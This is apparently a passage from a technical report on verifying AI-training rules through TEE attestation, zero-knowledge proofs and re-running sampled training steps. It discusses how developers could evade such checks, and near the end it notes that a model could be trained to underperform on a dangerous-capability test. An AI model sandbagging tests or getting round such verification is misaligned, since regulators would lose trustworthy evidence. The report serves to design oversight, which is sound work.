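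## Confidential computing: hiding the work and attesting to it

Customers who don't trust a provider with their files or telemetry can rent machines that use confidential computing, which runs the job in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read. This makes some checks harder, because the provider can no longer see most of what happens on the server. But the same hardware can sign a statement of which software the customer started, and the provider can check that statement without seeing the customer's data. Heim and colleagues therefore thought confidential computing might one day lift their 2024 limit on detailed checks.

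### How the hardware hides a job

The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can usually read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. Processors with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The hypervisor still controls how much memory and processor time this confidential virtual machine gets, but it can read the machine's memory only in encrypted form.

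AI jobs do most of their work on GPUs, which have their own memory. Nvidia has offered a confidential mode since the H100, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how this mode connects the GPU to the CPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, so software inside the virtual machine re-encrypts the data and copies it to a shared area called the bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it. Results return the same way. The data stays unencrypted inside the GPU (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*), so the arithmetic runs at full speed.

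### What the provider can still observe

The provider still has its customer and billing records, and it can measure network traffic and the current in the power cable. It can also stop the job. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential mode, assumes that whoever controls the host can cut off service. A provider that has to enforce a rule needs this ability, though a customer may see it as a weakness.

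In full confidential mode, the provider loses the GPU's detailed performance counters, which Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia disables to block side-channel attacks. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that one of Nvidia's profilers still starts in this mode but turns off its own GPU tracing. Wave, which uses a profiler to check a model's size, would presumably stop working. Technicians use a small management computer in each server to read temperatures and counters remotely, but in this mode Nvidia restricts it to basic information about the card's health. A separate development mode leaves the performance counters on, so anyone relying on the protection should check which mode the GPU is in.

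Asad and Grunseid report power draw and utilisation for GPUs in confidential mode, so these simpler readings are still available. But the provider would have to get them from software inside the customer's virtual machine. A signed statement that the virtual machine contains an agreed monitoring program would give the provider some reason to trust the readings. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could then run inside the TEE instead of in a sealed box beside the machine.

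That classifier would need retesting, because confidential mode can change a job's signature. In one of Asad and Grunseid's inference tests, turning it on cut GPU utilisation from 74% to 57% and power draw from 687 to 543 watts, because the GPU kept stopping to wait for data. Methods that rely on sensors outside the machine would need retesting for the same reason.

### Attestation, step by step

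The signed statement is called an attestation. Suppose a regulator has approved a program and published its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. A provider or regulator, acting as the verifier, can then use the attestation to check remotely that a customer's machine has started that program.

1. The machine measures its software as it starts. It hashes each piece and combines the result with the value already in a protected register: new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece). Each value depends on everything before it, so software that loads later cannot erase the record of what loaded earlier.
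2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The machine has to include it in its report, which stops a customer from reusing a report from an earlier, honest start.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the nonce and its firmware version. The signing key depends on a secret that the manufacturer fused into the chip. The GPU signs a report of its own.
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from each signing key to a root certificate belonging to Intel, AMD or Nvidia. This establishes that a genuine chip signed the report.
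5. The verifier compares the measurement with the approved hash, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and rejects firmware versions with known security holes.
6. If everything matches, whoever holds the decryption keys for the model and data releases them to the machine. A machine that fails the check gets nothing to work on.

According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this exchange typically happens once, at start-up, and does not slow later requests. The report therefore describes how the machine started, and the verifier has to rely on the approved software to resist changes after that.

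### A training run that reports only "within limits"

A provider learns little from the hash of a program it knows nothing about. Attestation becomes useful for enforcing a rule when the program itself checks the rule. Ansari lists several facts a developer might prove this way, including that a training run stayed below a compute limit, that it did not use a prohibited dataset, and that the developer ran a required safety test.

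Suppose the law requires a licence for training above 10²⁶ FLOP and a special report for any model trained mainly on DNA sequences. A customer wants to train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens and does not want the provider to know either number. The customer, provider and regulator agree on a logging program to run beside the training code in the TEE.

At each training step, the program counts the tokens and adds 6 × weights × tokens to a running total. With 4 million tokens in a batch, one step adds

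6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

After 3.75 million steps, the total is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 6% of the limit. The program also records where each data file came from and how many tokens it supplied. If 14.7 trillion tokens came from web pages and 0.3 trillion from a public genome archive, DNA made up 2% of the data. The program compares both results with the rules and releases a signed message containing only a job number and the words "within limits", while the full log stays encrypted.

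The program can connect the message to the attestation by creating a signing key inside the TEE and including its public half in the attestation report. Bicakci (2026) proposes a similar signed record in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, where a funding agency uses an AI model to help assess applications. The record links each application to the model, the scoring rules and the result, so an auditor can check that the agency used the declared model without the agency publishing it.

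The training example needs a more complex system than this description suggests. At 34% utilisation, the run would take about 2,400 H100s for 90 days, or 300 servers with eight GPUs each. Each server needs its own attestation, and the logging program has to combine their totals without counting any work twice or leaving any out.

Large training runs stop and restart. If the compute total reset to zero each time, a customer could split a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP into ten parts and receive ten accurate "within limits" messages. Each saved copy of the model has to include the total so far, protected against editing. The program also needs a rule for models brought in from elsewhere with no recorded history, because most of their training may already have happened.

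The data log has a different weakness. Trusted hardware can show that a program fetched data from a particular source, but not that the data is correct (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). A log entry for a public genome archive is therefore fairly informative, while an entry for the customer's own server could refer to any kind of data. Since the logging program can read the data without showing it to anyone, it could also check for DNA sequences, for example by counting long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. A customer could get around that simple test by encoding the sequences differently.

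The hardest part is isolating the logger from the customer's training code. Developers change this code constantly and won't want to send every version to a regulator. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the confidential virtual machine as having full privileges to configure the GPU. If the customer's code has those privileges, it may be able to run extra work without the logger recording it, or alter the logged total. The designers could confine the customer's code to a restricted part of the virtual machine, or an auditor could examine all of it under a confidentiality agreement.

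Gloria Z's report on TEEs in AI governance describes research prototypes that used a small model in a processor's protected memory. According to the report, nobody had yet tested the techniques on frontier models in ordinary commercial use.

### How many GPUs can work together

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that confidential computing did not yet support jobs running on several GPUs, citing an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues. This was already out of date, because Nvidia had released a mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s that assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them to one confidential virtual machine. The attestation covers the GPUs and the switches. This mode leaves NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted to keep the connections fast.

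The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink too. Nvidia's first general release for the B200 allowed only one GPU in each confidential virtual machine. But by June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were training models on eight B200s with encrypted links, and Verma and Drean were doing the same on eight of the newer B300s.

The established limit is eight GPUs per virtual machine. A customer can spread a job over many such machines, but a run on 38,000 H100s would need 4,750 of them, each with its own attestation. Confidential mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card move data directly into and out of a GPU. According to Asad and Grunseid, the data must instead travel through the processors at both ends, over the slow encrypted path. They did not measure how much this slows a job on several servers, and Verma and Drean also tested single servers.

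Nvidia describes its next platform, Rubin, as the first with a TEE that spans a whole rack. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch — again* reports that the 72-GPU version was in full production for release in autumn 2026. With one TEE per rack, the 38,000-chip run would need about 530 protected units instead of 4,750, but its data would still have to cross an ordinary network between racks.

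### What it costs in speed

Estimates of the slowdown range from almost nothing to about half of a machine's output.

| Job | Hardware | Output lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with adapted software | 8 B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference with adapted software | B300 server | 1% to 7.5% | Nvidia |
| Inference with unmodified software | 1 B200 | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
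| Inference with unmodified software, one request at a time | 8 B300s | 48% | Verma and Drean |
| 16-bit training of a 41-billion-weight model | 8 B200s | 12% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training of the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200s | 19% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-weight model | 8 B300s | 21% | Verma and Drean |
| LoRA fine-tuning of the same model | 8 B300s | 30% | Verma and Drean |

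All of these figures come from companies that sell confidential computing or the chips for it. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs a private AI service, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. These companies have an interest in showing that the technology is practical, though Tinfoil published some of the highest losses in the table.

The range is so wide because confidential mode slows communication much more than calculation. Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one inference test, the software sent about 185 commands for every decoding step, adding

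185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that normally took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single instruction. In a synthetic test, this cut the time for a confidential step from 2.4 times the normal time to 1.04 times.

Training depends more on the links between GPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption reduced the data rate over NVLink by 10% to 18%, and very small messages took about four times as long. They attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted communication, but Verma and Drean measured similar delays with and without NVLink encryption. Each exchange between GPUs took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on the B300, which encrypts NVLink, and 9 to 13 microseconds longer on the H200, which does not. They conclude that most of the delay is fixed set-up time in Nvidia's firmware. If so, faster encryption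 alone would not remove it.

A customer that needs 38,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need about 43,000 with a 12% loss, and about 48,000 with a 21% loss. These estimates leave out further delays between servers. A regulator that required confidential computing for large training runs would therefore make customers spend a good deal more on the same model or wait longer for it. For well-configured inference, the extra cost is small enough that some companies already pay it voluntarily.

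### Private AI services

Gloria Z describes AI products from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil that use TEEs to hide users' messages from the company running the service. Before sending anything, the user's app checks the server's attestation and sets up an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. Bicakci adds the example of Microsoft's Azure, which publishes a policy listing the approved model, software and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request). Bicakci also notes that Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference.

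These services give companies a commercial reason to fix problems that a regulator would otherwise have to pay someone to solve. A regulator could request the same attestations that a user's app requests. If the approved software also recorded how much computation it performed, or could not run without a safety filter, the regulator could verify those features without reading any conversations.

But a private chatbot runs a small number of programs that the company wants outsiders to trust, while a developer training a new model has no such outsiders to convince and changes its software often. The threat also differs, because the chatbot's user worries that the operator will snoop, whereas the regulator worries that the company asking to be trusted is cheating. Gloria Z warns that a company gains little commercially from protecting its service against an adversary as capable as a state.

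### Where attestation can go wrong

Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to steal the keys that sign its attestation reports. SecurityWeek describes one such attack, TEE.fail, which reads traffic between the processor and its memory and works against current versions of Intel's and AMD's technology. The GPU relies on the processor's TEE, so the attack also undermines Nvidia's attestation, even though Nvidia signs the GPU's report with a separate key. Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations. Nertney and Mandakolathur likewise list sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope for Nvidia's protection.

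How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the machine. An honest cloud provider has little reason to fear that a tenant has tampered with hardware in the provider's own building. The tenant could present a report signed with a key stolen from another machine, but the provider can check the chip's identity against its own inventory. The tenant is more exposed, because its privacy depends partly on the provider, which does have physical access. A regulator has more to fear from a company that owns its chips, since the company can both reach the machine and benefit from forging a report. Cameras, locked cages and tamper-evident seals help, though Gloria Z considers them inadequate for a treaty between states.

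An attacker may not need to break the hardware if the designers forgot to measure an important setting. Trail of Bits, a security company that audited WhatsApp's design, repeatedly found weaknesses of this kind, according to Gloria Z, who considers them perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. If the logging program in the training example reads the legal limit from an unmeasured settings file, the customer can change the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. The approved program, running on a genuine chip, could then sign a "within limits" message for a run fifty times too large.

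The remedy is to measure everything that can affect the result. Tinfoil includes the fingerprint of its settings file in the part of the system that the processor measures at start-up. A small program runs first, enforces those settings, checks the GPUs and adds the result to the report. This also narrows the gap between what the machine loaded and what it does later. But an attacker who finds a flaw in the operating system might still change the software while it runs, so designers leave out anything the job doesn't need, such as remote log-in.

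The approved program may also be wrong. If its author multiplied weights × tokens by 2, as for inference, instead of by 6, as for training, a run of 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would appear in the log as 8 × 10²⁵ and pass with every signature valid. Bicakci makes the same point about grant applications, where attestation can show that the agency used the declared model but not that the model judged the application well.

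Finding such mistakes takes ordinary software review, and reviewers need to know that the program they read is the one the machine runs. Developers can make this possible with a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program with the same hash. Few AI companies will publish their whole training system, but if the logging program is small and separate, a company could publish it and keep its training methods secret.

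The verifier has to trust the chip maker even if the program is perfect and nobody has tampered with the machine. Intel, AMD and Nvidia control the root certificates, and anyone able to issue certificates under them could create reports for machines that do not exist. Outsiders also have trouble checking that the hardware does what its makers claim. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) found that proprietary components and undocumented functions make the security claims of Nvidia's system hard to verify.

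A US provider checking an American customer may trust three large American chip companies. But if the reports were meant to show that American developers were obeying a treaty, China would have good reason not to trust those companies. Gloria Z suggests spreading the trust among several key holders and using security chips with published designs. Chips from open projects such as OpenTitan are already in commercial products, including some Chromebooks, but publishing a design does not show that a factory followed it. The same problem would apply to features that chip makers might add for governance.

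### Everything outside the virtual machine

Attestation has a more basic limit when the aim is to show that someone is not doing something, because each report covers only one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second one with different software, and that neither machine's report could show that the other existed. An operator could supply a valid report for every approved job and still run a prohibited job elsewhere.

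Gloria Z's example is a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Suppose the operator's reports seem to account for everything, but 1% of the computing power is actually free for other work. That hidden share performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

At that rate, the operator reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which the essay rounds to about 100. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses 10²⁴ FLOP as the strict threshold in its proposed treaty to restrict AI development. The calculation assumes the hidden chips always run at full speed. At 34% utilisation, the operator would need about 340 days.

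The danger depends heavily on the legal limit. The same hidden 1% would need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, even at full speed. The customer with 60,000 H100s could perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at the full 16-bit rate, so its unaccounted share would have to stay below the following levels.

| Limit on a training run | Largest share that could go unaccounted for | Equivalent number of H100s |
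|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 22% | 13,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2% | 1,300 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.22% | 130 |

A cloud provider can close much of this gap for a tenant renting virtual machines, because the provider controls the hypervisor and knows which machines it has started. In the modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, each GPU belongs entirely to one virtual machine at a time, so the provider can demand reports from 60,000 different GPUs and check their identities against its inventory. If all of them are in virtual machines whose approved software can perform only inference, the provider has much better evidence for the customer's claim than a telemetry classifier could give.

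The provider also has to check that the reports cover the whole rental period. One percent of a data centre's daily capacity can mean 100 of 10,000 GPUs working all day, or all 10,000 working for about 14 minutes. A customer might attest in the morning, restart its machines with different software, and then return to the approved program. Reloading a large model would use up some of those 14 minutes, and an honest provider would notice the restarts. It could then deny a restarted machine network access until the machine attested again.

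A provider cannot rely on the hypervisor on a bare-metal server, and a regulator cannot rely on it in a company's own data centre. Both would need evidence from outside the TEE, such as power readings, surprise tests of what is in a GPU's memory, or reruns of sampled declared work. None of these yet comes close to ruling out a hidden 1%. Even in Kimpson and colleagues' best case, power readings leave almost 6% of a machine's capacity unaccounted for.

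## Zero-knowledge proofs and re-running samples of training

A provider that relies on attestation has to trust the companies that make the chips. It would not have to if the customer supplied a mathematical proof, which anyone can check on an ordinary computer. The customer keeps its model and data to itself, and the provider learns only that a particular statement about them is true. Repeating a random sample of the customer's work to see whether it gives the declared result takes less computation, but someone else's machines then have to handle the model and data.

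### How a proof can hide the data

Both methods start with a commitment, a short value that the customer calculates from its hidden data and hands over. According to *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the data from it, and binding, meaning that the customer can't later produce different data to match it.

Suppose a customer trained one model in two stages, which used 3 and 4 units of computation, where a unit is 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer wants to show that the total is below 10 units (10²⁶ FLOP) without revealing how much each stage used. One common type of commitment has the form

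commitment = amount × G + random number × H

G and H are public points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which points are easy to add and multiply but there is no practical way to work backwards from the result. If the customer picks the random numbers 58 and 21 (real ones have dozens of digits), its commitments to the amounts 3 and 4 are 3G + 58H and 4G + 21H. The provider receives the two resulting points and can't tell which numbers produced them. If the commitments left out the random numbers, a provider that suspected the first amount was 3 could calculate 3G and see whether it matched.

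The provider now adds the two points together. The customer reveals that the amounts add up to 7 and the random numbers to 79, and the provider checks that 7G + 79H gives the same point.

A proof is sound if a dishonest customer has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted. To claim a total of 6 instead of 7, the customer would have to find a different random number that leads to the same point, which would take far longer than anyone could wait. A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. The provider learns that the total is 7 but can't tell whether the customer's numbers were 3 and 4 or, for example, 5 and 2.

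The customer could cheat in this simple version by committing to 12 and −5, so it also has to prove that neither amount is negative, for example by showing that each one appears in a public table of allowed values. A bigger problem is that the customer chose the 3 and the 4 itself, and nothing connects them to what the chips did unless the customer also proves the training calculation.

In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain that proof systems rewrite a calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. The verifier doesn't have to repeat them all. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if two lines agree at a point chosen at random, they are almost certainly the same line. Proof systems turn a table of billions of numbers into a polynomial, of which a straight line is a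 simple example, and test it at random points in the same way. Some systems choose each coordinate from about 2²⁵⁵ values, so a false table has practically no chance of passing.

The customer does most of the work, because it has to commit to the intermediate results of the calculation and build the proof from them. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) note that proving the training of a model with only 10 million weights can take more than 1,000 times as much work as the training itself. Because the proof uses whole numbers, the customer also usually proves something about a rounded copy of its model, whose answers may differ slightly from the original's.

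### Proving how a model was trained

In the most ambitious kind of proof, the customer shows that the whole training process started from certain weights, ran a declared program on a committed dataset, and produced a particular model. Allen and colleagues consider this much harder than proving inference, because training takes a long time and often involves randomness, and each step depends on the one before.

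Garg and colleagues published the first practical system in 2023. It handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical method, for models with about 1,000 parameters. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues ran the same software on their own hardware. The software took about an hour to calculate the commitment and another 10 minutes to produce the proof.

Kaizen, a system from 2024, can prove the training of a neural network, including the backward pass. On VGG-11, an image-recognition network with about 10 million weights, each training step takes about 15 minutes to prove. A modest run of 10,000 steps would therefore need

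10,000 × 15 minutes = 150,000 minutes ≈ 104 days.

The 70-billion-weight model in the attestation example needed 3.75 million steps. At 15 minutes per step, the proof would take about 107 years to generate, without accounting for the model being nearly 7,000 times larger than VGG-11. But a verifier can check a Kaizen proof in 0.13 seconds.

Fine-tuning with LoRA is a more realistic target for proof because it updates few weights. Akgül, Borg and colleagues use this to shrink the proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). Before training, the customer commits to its dataset, starting model and training settings. Each dataset entry includes a label for its source, licence and subject. The customer then proves for every step that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the update followed the declared settings, and combines these proofs into one.

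On a server with several GPUs, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove with a small LoRA and 31.2 seconds with one twice the size. At those rates, proving 10,000 steps would take about 47 and 87 hours, respectively. The combined proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in less than 0.2 seconds. The arithmetic that makes the proof possible also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2% to 3%.

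A few days of proving for a fine-tuning job might be acceptable, but the evidence for these figures is weak. Akgül and colleagues break down their figures by the size of the LoRA rather than the underlying model, so it's hard to say how long proving would take for a larger model. The training lengths are also inconsistent. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but Akgül and colleagues count a pass as 10,000 steps in their proving results.

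The proof relies on the customer's own labels, which is a weakness. In one test, Akgül and colleagues limited medical examples to 5% of each pass, and the proof showed that the customer had kept to the limit. But it counted only examples labeled "medical", so a customer could label DNA sequences as general text and still get a valid proof.

### Proving something about the finished model

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by leaving training out of the proof. The customer proves only how well the finished model performs on a test, using a procedure called commit-then-challenge.

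1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and the range of acceptable scores.
2. The customer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the customer.
4. The customer runs the model on them and returns the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score is in the acceptable range.

The customer is proving the claim

v = L(f(S))

where S is the set of test texts, f is the model with the committed weights, L is the scoring rule and v is the score. By default, L measures how much probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. The auditor can replace it with a different rule, for example one that compares the model's performance on two groups of people.

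The customer must commit to its model before seeing the texts, because otherwise it could train the model on exactly those texts or prepare a special model for the test. Once it has committed, it would have to break the commitment or the proof system to claim a false score. Liang and colleagues put the chance of that at less than one in 10³⁸.

The reported proving times on one A100 were 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking each proof took less than half a second. These times don't depend on how long the customer trained the model, because the proof covers only one run through the test text.

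However, nobody timed a complete proof. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers of the right dimensions, and added up the results. For some operations, they estimated the time from measurements at other sizes. A full proof also has to join the operations together, so it could well take longer than this total. Proving was up to 70 times slower when other people were using the test machine, so it may also be slow on shared cloud hardware.

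The customer must also commit to the weights once for each version of the model. For the smaller models this took 138 to 206 seconds. Liang and colleagues found that the time grew roughly in line with model size, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. If that rate held, a 70-billion-weight model would take between two and three hours, a small fraction of the months a developer spends training it.

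The length of the test is a bigger constraint. All these figures are for a single text of 512 tokens, or perhaps 400 words. Proving the score of a 13-billion-weight model on 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours on one GPU, though a customer could split the work among several. But many tests of dangerous abilities give a model software tools and let it work on a problem for hours. Proving the result of such a test would take far longer, and the auditor would also need evidence that the tools worked as claimed.

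The procedure also reveals more than a customer might expect. The proof hides the weights, but the auditor has to know the model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers, which is information researchers have tried to steal with magnetic sensors and antennas. The customer also sees the auditor's test. If the test contains sensitive questions about biological weapons, the company being checked now has them, and the auditor can't safely reuse them on that company's next model.

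Zhong and colleagues prove how a model behaves on every input within a small distance of a chosen one, whereas testing a model on selected texts guarantees nothing about other texts. For example, a hospital could prove that small changes to a patient's recorded symptoms would never change the model's prediction for that patient. Their system can produce such a proof for a network with 2.9 million weights in 5 minutes, and a verifier can check it in 10 seconds. The system does the computationally heavy search outside the proof, then proves only that the answer is correct. But 2.9 million weights is tiny for a language model, and "this model will never help anyone build a weapon" is much harder to express as a mathematical statement.

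### Matching proofs to prohibitions

Liang and colleagues' proof doesn't show what data the customer used or how much computation the training took. An auditor who knows the architecture can work out the number of weights, but the customer might have trained them on one trillion tokens or a hundred trillion. A regulator therefore has to start with what is prohibited and then decide what kind of proof would show whether a customer complied.

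| Prohibited activity | What the customer would have to prove | How practical it is |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁶ FLOP without a licence | Every step of the run, including the number of tokens | Far too slow for a large model |
| Training on excluded data, such as DNA | Every step, and that the committed dataset contains nothing excluded | Perhaps possible for small fine-tuning jobs |
| Releasing a model that does too well on a dangerous-capability test | The committed model's score on texts the auditor chose | Promising for short tests |
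| Training anything beyond the declared jobs | What every chip was doing the whole time | Not possible with a proof about one job |

An auditor can check for excluded data without relying on the customer's labels. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe ZKAudit, a system that can prove the answer to an auditor's question about hidden training data, such as whether it includes a particular copyrighted work. A regulator could use the same method to ask whether the data contain long DNA sequences. As with attestation, a model brought in from elsewhere would need its own record.

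The dangerous-capability test seems to be the best match, and it partly overcomes the limit Heim and colleagues described in 2024 on checking safety tests without access to the model. But a customer can still train the model to do badly on the test. The auditor chooses the type of test before the customer commits to a version of the model, so a customer that expects biology questions can teach its model to get them wrong, commit to that version and pass. A little more fine-tuning might then restore the ability. A zero-knowledge proof does not protect against this, because the score it proves is genuine. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest that an AI company might act like Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that behaved differently during emissions tests.

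A customer can also commit to a harmless model and give valid proofs of everything the regulator asks about it, while running a different model for its users. To show that the proofs apply to the model in use, the customer would have to prove that its answers to users came from the committed model.

Proofs of this kind exist, but Allen and colleagues consider them too slow for a service that answers large numbers of users. One way to save time is to prove only a random sample of answers. Another is to have the company commit to all the intermediate values behind an answer and let the verifier trace one random path through them, which adds only milliseconds. This second method works well against a company that runs a cheaper model than it advertised, but researchers haven't yet shown that it works against one that invents the intermediate values. Neither method would help with a model that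 a company keeps for internal use, because no outsider receives its answers.

The claim "I trained nothing else" is even harder to verify, and proofs have the same limitation here as attestation. Suppose a customer rents 60,000 H100s and supplies a valid proof for a training run that needed 2,400 of them. The proof would be the same whether the other 57,600 chips were idle, serving users or training a prohibited model. Proofs of more jobs wouldn't change that, because a proof about a job can't show how many chips there were in total.

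Baker and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the declared work was what the customer said it was and whether there was any undeclared work. Zero-knowledge proofs and repeating some of the work both help only with the first question, but the latter takes far less computation.

### Repeating a sample of the work

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a verifier might check training by re-running samples of it. As the customer trains a model, it keeps a transcript containing the training data, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The customer gives the verifier hashes of these so that it can't change them later. The verifier then selects some of the checkpoints at random. From each one, it repeats the training up to the next checkpoint using the declared data, and compares the result with what the customer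 saved.

If the customer secretly trained on different data, re-running part of the training should produce different weights from the ones it reported. The same should happen if the customer invented the checkpoints. As with the challenge texts, the verifier has to choose which parts to re-run after the customer has committed to its training record, or the customer could be honest about only those parts.

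This check has to run on machines that can read the model and data, which the provider has promised not to read. Baker and colleagues suggest using small trusted clusters that both sides can physically secure. The customer could keep its transcript encrypted in its own storage and send only the selected parts. The cluster would output "match" or "no match", and the two sides would then wipe it together. A cloud provider could host the cluster, though a customer might prefer a neutral company if the provider also develops AI. The cluster could also run inside a TEE, but that would again require trusting the chip maker.

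For the 70-billion-weight run, each checkpoint has to include the weights and two running averages for each weight, which a common training method uses to calculate updates. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint takes up 70 billion × 12 bytes, or 840 gigabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would produce 3,750 checkpoints and fill about 3.2 petabytes. Saving one every 10,000 steps would need a tenth of the storage, but each sample would take ten times as much computing to repeat.

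### How many samples are enough

If the customer falsified a share f of the segments between checkpoints, each random sample has a chance of 1 − f of missing the fraud. With k samples, the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the customer declared only web text but used DNA sequences in 5% of the segments. With 20 samples, the verifier has a 64% chance of catching this (1 − 0.95²⁰), and with 59 samples, the chance is 95%.

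| Share of segments falsified | Samples for a 95% chance of detection | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

The number of samples needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run, so this method suits large runs particularly well. With 3,750 segments, repeating 59 of them takes about 1.6% of the original computation. The original run used 2,400 H100s for 90 days, and a cluster of 300 could check the sample in about 11 days. Finding fraud in only 1% of the segments would take 299 samples, or about 8% of the original computation.

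A customer gains little by spreading false steps across many segments. If every segment contained one, re-running any one segment could expose the fraud, provided that the false step changed the result by more than the verifier tolerates. The customer would do better to put all the false steps next to each other in as few segments as possible.

Whether a small amount of fraud matters depends on the rule. If the rule limits computation, a developer gains almost nothing by hiding 1% of a run. But if the rule bans any use of DNA data, a developer might get what it wants from much less than 1% of the run, and a sample of 59 segments would probably miss it.

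### When honest results differ

Repeating a calculation on another computer often gives a slightly different result. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order of operations matters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. GPUs split large sums among thousands of small processors, and a different model of GPU, or a new version of its software, may combine the pieces in a different order.

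One solution is to make the results match exactly. Allen and colleagues describe software that forces different kinds of hardware to add numbers in the same order. Another method they describe calculates with extra precision, rounds the results and records any close rounding decisions so that the verifier can copy them. Exact matching makes cheating easy to recognise, but the customer has to train with this software from the start, and training may be slower.

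The other solution is to accept small differences, but a dishonest customer can then repeatedly push the weights in a forbidden direction by slightly less than the permitted difference. Ge and colleagues address this with a verifier that adds up the differences it finds and rejects the run once the total exceeds a fixed limit for the whole run. Rounding differences in an honest run add up to only a small part of that limit.

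They built this into a system for training with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to protect the people whose records are in the data. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might leave it out and claim that it hadn't. In their design, an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations and sends the result of each step to a TEE on the server's main processor. The TEE chooses at random whether to repeat a step only after it has received the result, so no one can know in advance which results it will check.

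If the TEE checks each step with probability p, and the company falsifies M steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If a checker re-runs each training step with probability 0.1, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 false steps, but only a 65% chance if there are 10. Ge and colleagues accept this because 50 false steps, chosen to help the company as much as possible, usually improved the model's test score by less than one point. They studied companies that wanted a more accurate model, so their result doesn't show that 50 false steps are harmless when the aim is to teach the model a forbidden skill.

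Checking 10% of the steps increased training time by only 4.4% to 14.9% on small language models, whereas training entirely inside the TEE took eight to nine times as long. The system also works with older GPUs that have no confidential mode. Its main limitation is scale. Ge and colleagues used a single GPU, and the main processor has to repeat the selected steps fast enough to keep up with training. On their largest models, checking 15% of the steps instead of 10% roughly doubled the extra time, to between 26% and 30%, because the checks fell behind. For a run on thousands of GPUs, the verifier would need its own GPU cluster.

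The verifier also has to measure the normal differences again whenever the customer switches GPU type, and possibly after a software update. Otherwise it may reject honest work. If the customer disputes a rejection, the two sides can find the first step where their results differ by comparing results halfway through the segment, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a segment of 1,000 steps, this takes about ten comparisons. A neutral expert then has to examine only that step, which exposes much less of the customer's work than investigating the whole run.

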